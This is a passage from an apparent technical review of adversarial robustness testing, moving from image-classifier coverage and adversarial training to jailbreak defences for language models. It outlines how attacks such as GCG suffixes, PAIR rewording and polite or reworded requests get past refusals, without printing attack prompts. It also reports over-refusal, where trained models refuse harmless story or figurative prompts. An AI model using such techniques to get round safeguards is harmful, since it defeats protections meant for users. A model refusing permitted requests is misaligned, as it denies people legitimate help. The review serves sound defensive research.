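Retraining raises accuracy on the stored test from 0% to 100%, but the attacker can cause an equally bad error by moving to (1.5, 0.5). Of the weights in the table, only (1, 1) give the right answer everywhere in the permitted region.

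Storing both failures does not guarantee a fix either. The weights (1, 1) with a bias of −1.5 pass both tests but fail at (0.5, 0.5). For a linear classifier, testing all four corners of the region would show whether it fails anywhere inside, because the lowest score is always at a corner. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so its permitted region has 2³⁰⁷² corners, too many to test, and a neural network can also fail between them. PGD training instead searches for a new point where the model fails at every update.

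Testing a retrained network on attacks stored before retraining can overstate its robustness. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network looked far more robust than it was when they tested it on similar attacks, transferred from an ordinarily trained copy. A convincing evaluation therefore has to state the perturbation budget, recompute the attack on the retrained network, and use an attack as strong as AutoAttack.

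### Coverage and robustness in 100 networks

Coverage-guided test generators rest on the assumption that tests with higher coverage lead to more robust networks. Dong and colleagues examined this assumption with 100 networks. They trained 25 on MNIST or CIFAR-10, using four families of architecture, and attacked each with three methods: FGSM; JSMA, which changes the few most influential pixels; and C&W, which searches for a small perturbation that causes a confident error. They then retrained each network separately on the examples from each attack, which produced the other 75.

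The researchers computed 25 metrics: eight coverage measures, two robustness measures, and 15 measures of attacks and defences. The two robustness measures were the CLEVER score and the Lipschitz constant, not accuracy under attack. The CLEVER score uses gradients at points sampled near an image to estimate how large a perturbation must be before it can change the prediction. The Lipschitz constant limits how much the network's output can change for a given change in input. For example, if a layer has two neurons with input weights (2, −1) and (0.5, 1), the larger sum of absolute weights is 3, so changing each input by 0.1 changes either neuron's output by at most 0.3. In a simple network, multiplying the layers' limits gives a limit for the whole network.

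Neuron coverage and the CLEVER score had a Kendall correlation between −0.16 and −0.29. A correlation of −0.29 means that, if there are no ties, the network with higher coverage has the lower CLEVER score in nearly two thirds of pairs. Neuron coverage had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. The only positive correlation between a coverage measure and a robustness measure was a weak one on CIFAR-10, for a measure that counts neurons whose outputs exceed their training range.

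Dong and colleagues measured coverage with the same test images for every network, so these correlations do not directly show whether better tests lead to better networks. They tested this more directly by comparing how much adding adversarial examples raised coverage with how much retraining on such examples changed robustness. They again found no positive correlation, and one measure correlated negatively with CLEVER on CIFAR-10. However, all the added inputs came from attacks rather than a coverage-guided generator. The CLEVER score also depends on gradients, so gradient masking could distort it.

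Dong and colleagues suggest that the coverage measures may be too weak to distinguish robust networks from fragile ones. They cite earlier work that found adversarial examples throughout the regions into which coverage measures divide a network's behaviour. One correctly classified input in a region does not rule out an error elsewhere in it. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) likewise reports that failures still turn up after neuron coverage reaches 100%.

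Later studies also cast doubt on the value of neuron coverage. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) summarises several of them. Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) found that including neuron coverage in the search led to fewer failing inputs, which fits DeepXplore's results, where the coverage term reduced the number of disagreements. They also doubted that coverage was a meaningful goal for a test generator. Yan and colleagues (2020) found no correlation between coverage measures and robustness, and Pavlitskaya and colleagues found no evidence that the coverage measures they studied could help improve it.

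### Newer coverage measures

Some researchers have responded by designing better coverage measures. Yuan and colleagues argued in 2023 that most earlier measures cut a neuron's continuous output at arbitrary thresholds, and they wanted a measure that also accounted for correlations between neurons. Their Neural Coverage (NLC) measure averages the absolute covariances between the outputs of all the neurons in each layer, then adds up these averages across layers. For a single neuron, this is the variance of its output, so tests that spread the output more widely score higher.

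In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) object that NLC can fall when a developer adds tests. For example, if two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the original tests are still in the set.

Yuan and colleagues proposed updating the score only when it rises, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. If the +10 and −10 tests come first, the score stays at 100 and the other two are ignored. If the +5 and −5 tests come first, all four count and the score ends at 62.5. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered NLC by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a developer cannot tell when testing is complete.

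Other new measures are based on decision paths through the network or causal relations between neurons. Input Domain Coverage uses a generative model, rather than the network's neurons, to convert each image into a short list of features, then counts how many combinations of features the tests include. Kim and colleagues note that it correlates strongly with fault detection. But finding more faults does not necessarily make retraining more effective. In the twenty-minute comparison of fuzzers, ADAPT found more failing inputs than RobOT, but retraining on ADAPT's inputs improved robustness less.

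Wang, Chen and colleagues abandoned coverage and argued that their own score, first-order loss, correlates with robustness. For each of four datasets, they took the original network and two retrained ones, one with 5% of the generated tests added and the other with 10%, and ran new attacks on all three. The more robust the network was, the closer to zero its adversarial examples scored. However, the score is also close to zero whenever the gradient is, so a network with masked gradients would look robust by this measure.

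### DeepSensor and 500 stored PGD examples

Jin and colleagues compared generated tests with examples from PGD. Their test generator, DeepSensor, looks for inputs that activate the neurons most responsible for changes in the loss. It measures responsibility with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the participants.

Suppose random noise raises a network's loss by 0.9 when neurons A and B are both active, by 0.4 with only A, by 0.1 with only B, and by 0 with neither. Neuron A contributes 0.4 if it joins first and 0.8 if it joins after B, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.6. The same calculation gives B a value of 0.3. DeepSensor calls a neuron excitable if its Shapley value exceeds a threshold, 0.5 by default, so only A is excitable.

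DeepSensor then searches for images that make as many neurons excitable as possible. It keeps 100 altered copies of the seed image and repeatedly moves each one towards its own best version so far and the best version in the group. The search needs no gradients, but it is slow. Making 100 tests for a VGG16 network took about 18 minutes.

Jin and colleagues retrained each network for 20 epochs on 500 ordinary images and 500 tests generated from them, then attacked it with PGD. The attack's success rate fell about 1.6 times as much with DeepSensor's tests as with those from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepHunter. DeepSensor's tests also raised the average CLEVER score by 0.12, about three times the rise with the other generators' tests.

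For the baseline labelled "PGD-AT", Jin and colleagues replaced the 500 generated tests with 500 PGD examples and trained on the same examples for 20 epochs. Full PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images and 200 epochs, computes 10 million perturbations, each on the network's current weights. The experiment therefore compares two fixed sets of inputs, which makes it less informative about adversarial training than the label suggests. DeepSensor's set protected better against JSMA and DeepFool (which looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error) and no worse against FGSM and PGD.

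The attack settings raise a further doubt. Jin and colleagues list PGD budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for ImageNet. If these are ℓ∞ budgets on the usual scale from 0 to 1, the CIFAR-10 budget is about 77 intensity levels, almost ten times the standard 8/255, and the ImageNet budget lets an attacker turn any image uniformly grey. Yet the study reports that retraining with DeepSensor's tests lowered attack success by more than 70 percentage points in every case in the comparison with PGD-AT. On CIFAR-10, that would mean at least 70% accuracy under attack at a budget of 0.3, while the best network on RobustBench has 75.28% at 8/255. A weak attack or masked gradients would be a likelier explanation than real robustness. The study did not use AutoAttack, which might have shown which explanation was right.

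### Adding tests to an adversarially trained network

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2021) used a much stronger test in *Robust Active Learning*. They mainly studied how to choose which images to label when a developer can afford to label only some. They adversarially trained networks on the images chosen by 11 selection rules, including DeepGini and random selection. Random selection produced the most robust networks. Robustness tended to be lower the more the network's uncertainty about the chosen images differed from its uncertainty about the whole pool, with an average correlation of −0.65 on SVHN.

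They therefore designed a rule, DRE, that copies the pool's mix of certain and uncertain images. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the output probabilities, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. If 60% of the pool has low entropy, 30% medium and 10% high, a selection of 100 images contains about 60, 30 and 10 images from those groups. A rule that selects the most uncertain images would take all 100 from the high-entropy group.

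Guo and colleagues selected between 1% and 10% of the test images, made adversarial examples from them, and retrained on these examples together with the original training data. An attack algorithm made the examples, so the experiment compares ways of choosing seeds rather than ways of generating tests. They then measured robustness with AutoAttack, using a perturbation budget of 8/255 for SVHN and CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for the other two datasets. The table shows results with 4% of the test set.

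| Dataset and network | AutoAttack accuracy before | After, random selection | After, DRE | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after, DRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 76.17% | 75.08% | 76.88% | 98.69% | 98.54% |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-5 | 34.06% | 28.43% | 36.64% | 72.55% | 69.64% |
| SVHN, VGG8 | 35.94% | 37.09% | 38.46% | 83.95% | 86.40% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 40.71% | 43.30% | 43.94% | 69.54% | 75.76% |
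| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 42.65% | 45.29% | 45.40% | 73.11% | 82.60% |

The paper's text describes the starting networks as ordinarily trained, but its results table lists them as adversarially trained. The table must be right, because ordinarily trained networks in the same paper reached at most 0.20% accuracy under AutoAttack. The experiment therefore tests whether training on extra test inputs helps an adversarially trained network. With DRE, robust accuracy rose on every dataset, by 0.7 to 3.2 points.

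On CIFAR-10, much of the gain may come from additional training rather than from the tests. Selecting 1% of the test set instead of 4% lowered the VGG16 network's score by only 0.3 points, to 43.62%. Guo and colleagues did not report a network retrained for the same number of epochs without new images. The ResNet-18's clean accuracy rose by 9.5 points, which also suggests that its first round of training was incomplete. Wang and Liu's ResNet-18, with plain PGD training, reached 82.92% on clean images and 46.74% under AutoAttack, slightly better than the retrained network on both measures.

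The ResNet-18 figures are also less certain than the others, because the published table gives identical robust accuracies for this network and a second ResNet. The Fashion-MNIST results are better evidence that the choice of images matters, because random selection lowered robust accuracy by 5.6 points while DRE raised it by 2.6. However, DRE also lowered clean accuracy by 2.9 points.

Wang, Wei and colleagues used CLOVER to find failing inputs for adversarially trained networks but did not retrain the networks on them, so it remains unclear whether the inputs would be useful as training data.

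The next table sets out how each study measured robustness after retraining.

| Study | Budget in the evaluation | Attack recomputed on the retrained network | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobOT, Wang, Chen and colleagues | FGSM steps from 0.01 on CIFAR-10 to 0.3 on MNIST | Unclear: the definition requires it, but the experiment describes one set per dataset | No |
| CLOVER, Wang, Wei and colleagues | About four intensity levels for PGD on CIFAR-10 | No | No |
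| DeepSensor, Jin and colleagues | 0.3, or 0.5 on ImageNet | Yes | No |
| DRE, Guo and colleagues | 8/255, or 0.3 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | Yes | Yes |

Only the DRE experiment combines a standard budget, a recomputed attack and AutoAttack, and its gains are by far the smallest, at about three points. In their longest runs, RobOT and CLOVER raised accuracy on their CIFAR-10 validation examples by 27 and 81 points. Much of the difference is because the RobOT and CLOVER networks had no earlier adversarial training, but their weaker evaluations also make gains easier to achieve. None of the four studies compares a network retrained only on generated tests with one trained with the full PGD loop.

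### Fog and blur

A developer may care more about fog, blur or a dirty lens than about an attacker. Protection against one kind of change does not guarantee protection against the other, as the two-input classifier shows. With weights (2, −1) and a bias of −0.5, darkening both values of (1, 1) by the same amount t lowers the score by only t, because the two weights partly cancel. The classifier is therefore correct for any darkening below 0.5. An attacker who moves the values in opposite directions lowers the score three times as fast and succeeds by changing each value by about 0.17. The classifier already labels darkened copies within the 0.5 range correctly, so training on them would give no reason to change these weights.

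The weights (1, 1) withstand every change of up to 0.5 per value. But darkening both values by 0.8 gives a score of 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the picture is misclassified. A change like this can be far outside an attacker's budget and still leave the picture easy for a person to recognise.

Experiments with real networks give only partial answers. In a control experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, training on random noise gave almost no protection against FGSM. FuzzInsight retrained networks on images with fog, rain and blur, but tested them on the same kinds of change and not on PGD. Conversely, AdvProp used adversarial examples to improve accuracy on corrupted images, but it is not a defence against attacks.

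In Wang, Chen and colleagues' experiments, retraining on tests from coverage-guided generators gave some protection against attack examples. It raised accuracy on the FGSM and PGD validation set by an average of 31 points for DLFuzz, 48 for DeepXplore and 53 for ADAPT. This is weak evidence that training on natural changes to inputs would stop an attacker, because DeepXplore and DLFuzz follow gradients as attacks do, and the validation examples came from weak attacks. Training on attack examples also gave limited protection against the generators' tests, especially on CIFAR-10.

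## Adversarial training and generated tests for language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can change an image slightly by raising a pixel value from 120 to 121, but no token is a small step away from "cat". A signed gradient step on a sentence therefore does not produce another sentence, and the attacker has to add or replace whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens to append to a request, far too many to try.

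A small change is also hard to define. Adding "not" changes one token but reverses a sentence's meaning, and putting a request into the past tense can change many tokens without changing its purpose. Most work on language models avoids this problem by fixing the desired answer. In jailbreaking, the attacker tries to get a harmful reply to a harmful request, and the trainer wants the model to refuse however the attacker words it. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful reply.

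Two attacks recur in the experiments. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) searches for a string of tokens to append to the request, and PAIR uses a second language model to reword the request repeatedly. In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues introduced R2D2, which trains a model on GCG strings and updates them during training. According to *MixAT* (2025), R2D2 takes more than 100 GPU-hours for a model with 7 billion weights.

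### Perturbing embeddings instead of words

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Gradient steps can change these numbers. Suppose the embedding of "cat" is (1.0, 0.2) and that of "dog" is (0.8, 0.5). A signed step of 0.05 might move "cat" to (1.05, 0.15), which is not the embedding of any word. Nobody could type this input, but a trainer can feed it to the network directly.

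Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, built a training method on this idea, continuous adversarial training or CAT. Each training example has a harmful request x, a harmful reply h and a refusal r. The inner attack takes ten signed gradient steps on the embeddings of x to make h more probable. It may move each token's embedding by at most ε, which is between 5% and 10% of the average embedding's size, depending on the model. The outer step then changes the weights to lower

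−log p(r | x + δ) + log p(h | x + δ) − log p(b | a)

where a is an ordinary request and b its answer. The first term rewards the refusal and the second penalises the harmful reply. The third preserves usefulness, because without it a model can satisfy the other two by refusing everything.

If the attacked model gives the refusal a probability of 0.2 and the harmful reply 0.5, the first two terms add up to 1.61 − 0.69 = 0.92. If training changes these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.1, the sum falls to 0.51 − 2.30 = −1.79. The second term can fall without limit as the harmful reply becomes less probable, so Xhonneux and colleagues almost flatten each of the two terms once it passes a cut-off. As in BETA-AT, the attacker and the trainer have different objectives, because the attacker raises the probability of h and ignores r.

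CAT needs ten forward and ten backward passes to compute a perturbation, while R2D2 needs 2,565 forward and five backward passes. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that CAT reduces computation over a whole training run by a factor of 299. They also tried a single step of size ε, the counterpart of FGSM training, which left models about as robust as ten steps did but slightly less useful.

Training on embedding attacks, which nobody could type as text, also protected models against attacks that use real text. Robustness did not improve in a control run with the same fine-tuning but no attack, so the perturbations were responsible. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but the p-value of 0.0075 suggests that this correlation was computed from only about four models.

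### Perturbing internal activations

Fine-tuning may hide harmful abilities without removing them. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) therefore attacked the model's internal activations, where they expected the network to represent more abstract features. Their method, latent adversarial training (LAT), uses PGD to perturb activations only at prompt positions in four layers, with a separate ℓ2 budget for each layer. In the jailbreak experiments, they combined LAT with embedding attacks.

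Compared with ordinary refusal training, LAT lowered PAIR's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 14.3% to 3.3% and GCG's from 3.9% to 0.9%. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 63.9% to 61.3%. In similar experiments on Llama 2, LAT used nine times as many passes as refusal training, and R2D2 used 6,558 times as many.

### Combining embedding attacks with real text

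These success rates look much less impressive in later tests. *MixAT* counts a defence as broken on a request if any of the attacks it tries succeeds, much as AutoAttack does for images. Its own method first rewords a harmful request using a fixed set of persuasion strategies, then perturbs the embeddings of the new wording. The table shows results for Zephyr 7B. XSTest prompts sound dangerous but are harmless, so it is better for a model to answer more of them.

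| Training | MMLU | XSTest prompts answered | GCG success | PAIR success | Any attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 56.2% | 98.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 100.0% |
| R2D2 | 56.1% | 33.6% | 0.0% | 7.5% | 77.5% |
| CAT | 54.8% | 50.8% | 5.0% | 42.5% | 70.0% |
| LAT, version that stays close to the original model | 55.4% | 93.2% | 45.0% | 85.0% | 97.5% |
| Reworded requests only | 56.4% | 94.0% | 55.0% | 15.0% | 77.5% |
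| MixAT | 55.8% | 74.0% | 12.5% | 0.0% | 15.0% |

R2D2 stopped GCG, the attack it had trained on, but some other attack succeeded on more than three quarters of the requests. Training only on reworded requests had the opposite weakness. MixAT resisted both kinds of attack much better, though all the rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a test set of only 40 requests, so MixAT's 15% would be six requests.

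The two papers report conflicting results for PAIR. Xhonneux and colleagues measured success rates of 40% against R2D2 and 10% against CAT, almost the reverse of the figures in the table. With 40 requests, chance is unlikely to produce this difference, so the way each team ran the attack must strongly affect the results.

### Why robustness carries over, and what it costs

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a theoretical reason why embedding attacks protect against altered text. They study a simplified transformer that predicts a number from examples in its prompt, and they prove an upper limit on its error when an attacker changes some of those examples. The main part of the limit is divided by

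σ⁴ + ε⁴

where ε is the budget in embedding space and σ is the smallest singular value of the embedding matrix, the least that the matrix stretches an input in any of its main directions. A larger ε therefore lowers the limit. But with σ = 1 and the paper's experimental budget of 0.05, ε⁴ is only about 0.000006 and the limit hardly moves. The theorem explains the direction of the effect better than its size, and an upper limit can fall without the actual error falling.

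The theorem also suggests that singular values should be neither very large nor very small, so Fu and Wang's ER-CAT extends CAT with a penalty on the variance of these values. Their tests on six models give a recent measure of how much this kind of training lowers answer quality. They measure quality as the rate at which a judge model prefers the tested model's answers to those of an older reference model, adjusted for length.

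| Model | GCG success: original / CAT / ER-CAT | Answer quality: original / CAT / ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6% / 12.6% / 16.4% | 76.9% / 36.7% / 65.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6% / 7.4% / 7.6% | 91.0% / 15.8% / 29.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0% / 23.6% / 15.6% | 86.7% / 67.5% / 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2% / 3.4% / 2.4% | 86.0% / 45.7% / 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2% / 20.6% / 16.8% | 91.1% / 77.1% / 74.1% |
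| Gemma 2B | 41.8% / 18.0% / 16.0% | 64.0% / 41.8% / 40.4% |

On average, CAT cut GCG's success rate from 54% to 14% but lowered answer quality from 83% to 47%. MMLU scores in the earlier table barely changed, so exam scores are a poor measure of this loss in quality.

ER-CAT greatly improved answer quality on Vicuna and Mistral, but PAIR's success rate against Vicuna doubled to 16.0%. Fu and Wang gave the safety loss a weight of 0.1 in ER-CAT and 0.5 in CAT, so the lower weight may account for some of the improvement in answers. Varying the weight of the new penalty between 0.2 and 1.0 had no consistent effect.

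### Refusing harmless requests

The closest counterpart to lost clean accuracy is over-refusal, which *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes as refusal that spreads from harmful prompts to harmless ones. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but told one when asked politely. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly blunt commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse requests phrased that way. Polite wording also got it to answer harmful requests.

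Standard exams can miss this because they usually leave out the chat template, the formatting that marks a message as coming from a user. Results also depend on which harmless prompts are used. *MixAT* reports that CAT's Zephyr model answered 97.5% of simple harmless requests but only 50.8% of XSTest. Sheshadri and colleagues measured 99.8% compliance for their Llama 3 model on harmless requests written by GPT-4, whereas a Llama 3 model trained with LAT answered 63.6% of XSTest in *MixAT*'s tests. After MixAT's own training, Llama 3 answered 40.0% of XSTest, down from 98.0%.

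*CHASE* (2026) trained a defender against an attacker that learns to reword requests by reinforcement learning. The defender answered only 24% of 25 harmless prompts that used figurative language, and it also refused most harmless prompts framed as games or stories. The paper defends these refusals by arguing that fictional framings dominate real jailbreaks. That may justify some caution about stories, but it hardly justifies refusing to explain how to kill a frozen computer program.

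Models can refuse too much even without adversarial training. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) found that the standard Llama 3 8B model refused 5.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 67.2% of those in OR-Bench, another test of over-refusal. Measuring the effect of adversarial training on over-refusal therefore requires testing the same model on the same prompts before and after training. The paper's remedy, which changes how the model chooses its words without changing its weights, lowered the OR-Bench figure to 30.9%, while the average refusal rate on malicious prompts stayed at about 99%.

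Models that refuse more are not necessarily safer. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audited 21 models and found over-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70%, with almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful compliance. The model that refused most still complied with 11.7% of harmful prompts. These models differ in many ways, so the audit does not rule out a trade-off when one model is given stronger adversarial training. Xhonneux and colleagues saw such a trade-off when they varied the budget for a single model.

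### Turning generated prompts into training data

Embedding attacks still need prompts to start from. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that small, fixed sets of prompts explain why trained models can resist an elaborate attack yet fail when someone translates a request or puts it into the past tense. Generated prompts can fill some of these gaps. The usual procedure is:

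1. Generate many harmful prompts with a language model.
2. Run them on the target model and have a judge model score the replies.
3. Remove near-duplicates.
4. Pair each remaining prompt with the desired answer, usually a refusal.
5. Fine-tune on these pairs together with ordinary conversations.
6. Test on prompts built from requests that were not in the training data.

Sheshadri and colleagues handled the third step by grouping prompts with similar meanings and keeping one from each group. Hu and colleagues started from harmful replies and used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, to write 1,000 prompts that might lead to each reply. They kept the 16 most effective prompts per harmful behaviour, 1,600 in all, and ran continuous adversarial training on them. This training reruns the embedding attack from the same fixed prompts as the model's weights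 change. Hu and colleagues report substantially higher robustness than earlier methods.

They also prove that robustness on generated prompts is close to robustness on real ones if the generator imitates real prompts closely enough. This guarantee does not directly cover the 1,600 training prompts, because keeping only the most effective prompts changes the distribution.

*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) keeps its search varied by storing prompts in a grid, with categories of risk along one side and styles of attack along the other. As *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains, the method picks a stored prompt and a target cell in each round, and a language model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell. The method then uses a preference model to determine whether the new prompt replaces the one already there. Each cell holds one prompt, so a grid with ten categories on each side holds at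 most 100, however many effective variants of one idea the search finds.

The grid serves the same purpose as coverage in an image fuzzer and has a similar limitation. People choose the categories beforehand, so a full grid gives no information about attacks outside them.

### EMBERS and research tasks

Generated tests can also target ordinary mistakes. *EMBERS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests deep research systems, which use a language model to search the web over many steps and then answer a question. Its fuzzer starts from questions that a system answered correctly three times in a row. It then changes the question or one of the system's searches in a way that should not change the answer, for example by replacing a name with an indirect description. A language model writes the change and checks its facts online, and another judges the system's new answer.

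In 24-hour runs across 16 settings, EMBERS found 8,340 apparent failures. Human reviewers examined a sample of 384 tests and found that 88.8% kept all the information needed to reach the original answer. The most common fault was a lost clue that left the question ambiguous, which happened when the fuzzer obscured a description or some context. The two rules that do this also produced the highest failure rates, 55% and 66%. Some of those failures were probably caused by faulty questions rather than model errors, a problem similar to that of the image generators that turned a 5 into another digit.

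Li and colleagues then fine-tuned one of the models, WebSailor-32B, on records of its test runs. They first trained it to imitate the runs that ended in a correct answer, then trained it further using correct runs as good examples and incorrect runs as bad ones. The reviewers agreed with the automatic judge on 88% of the sampled answers, so if the training runs were similar, about one in eight had the wrong label.

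After fine-tuning, the share of questions that the model answered correctly in all three attempts rose from 48.5% to 54.5% on FRAMES, a set of 824 research questions, and from 60.4% to 69.6% on a set of 230 questions in Chinese. Neither set supplied training data, which makes this a cleaner test than FuzzInsight's retraining on altered test images. But Li and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model only with the original, and training for as long on runs from unaltered questions might have helped just as much. They also say they have not yet tested whether the fine-tuned model copes better with altered questions, the weakness that the fuzzer was built to find.
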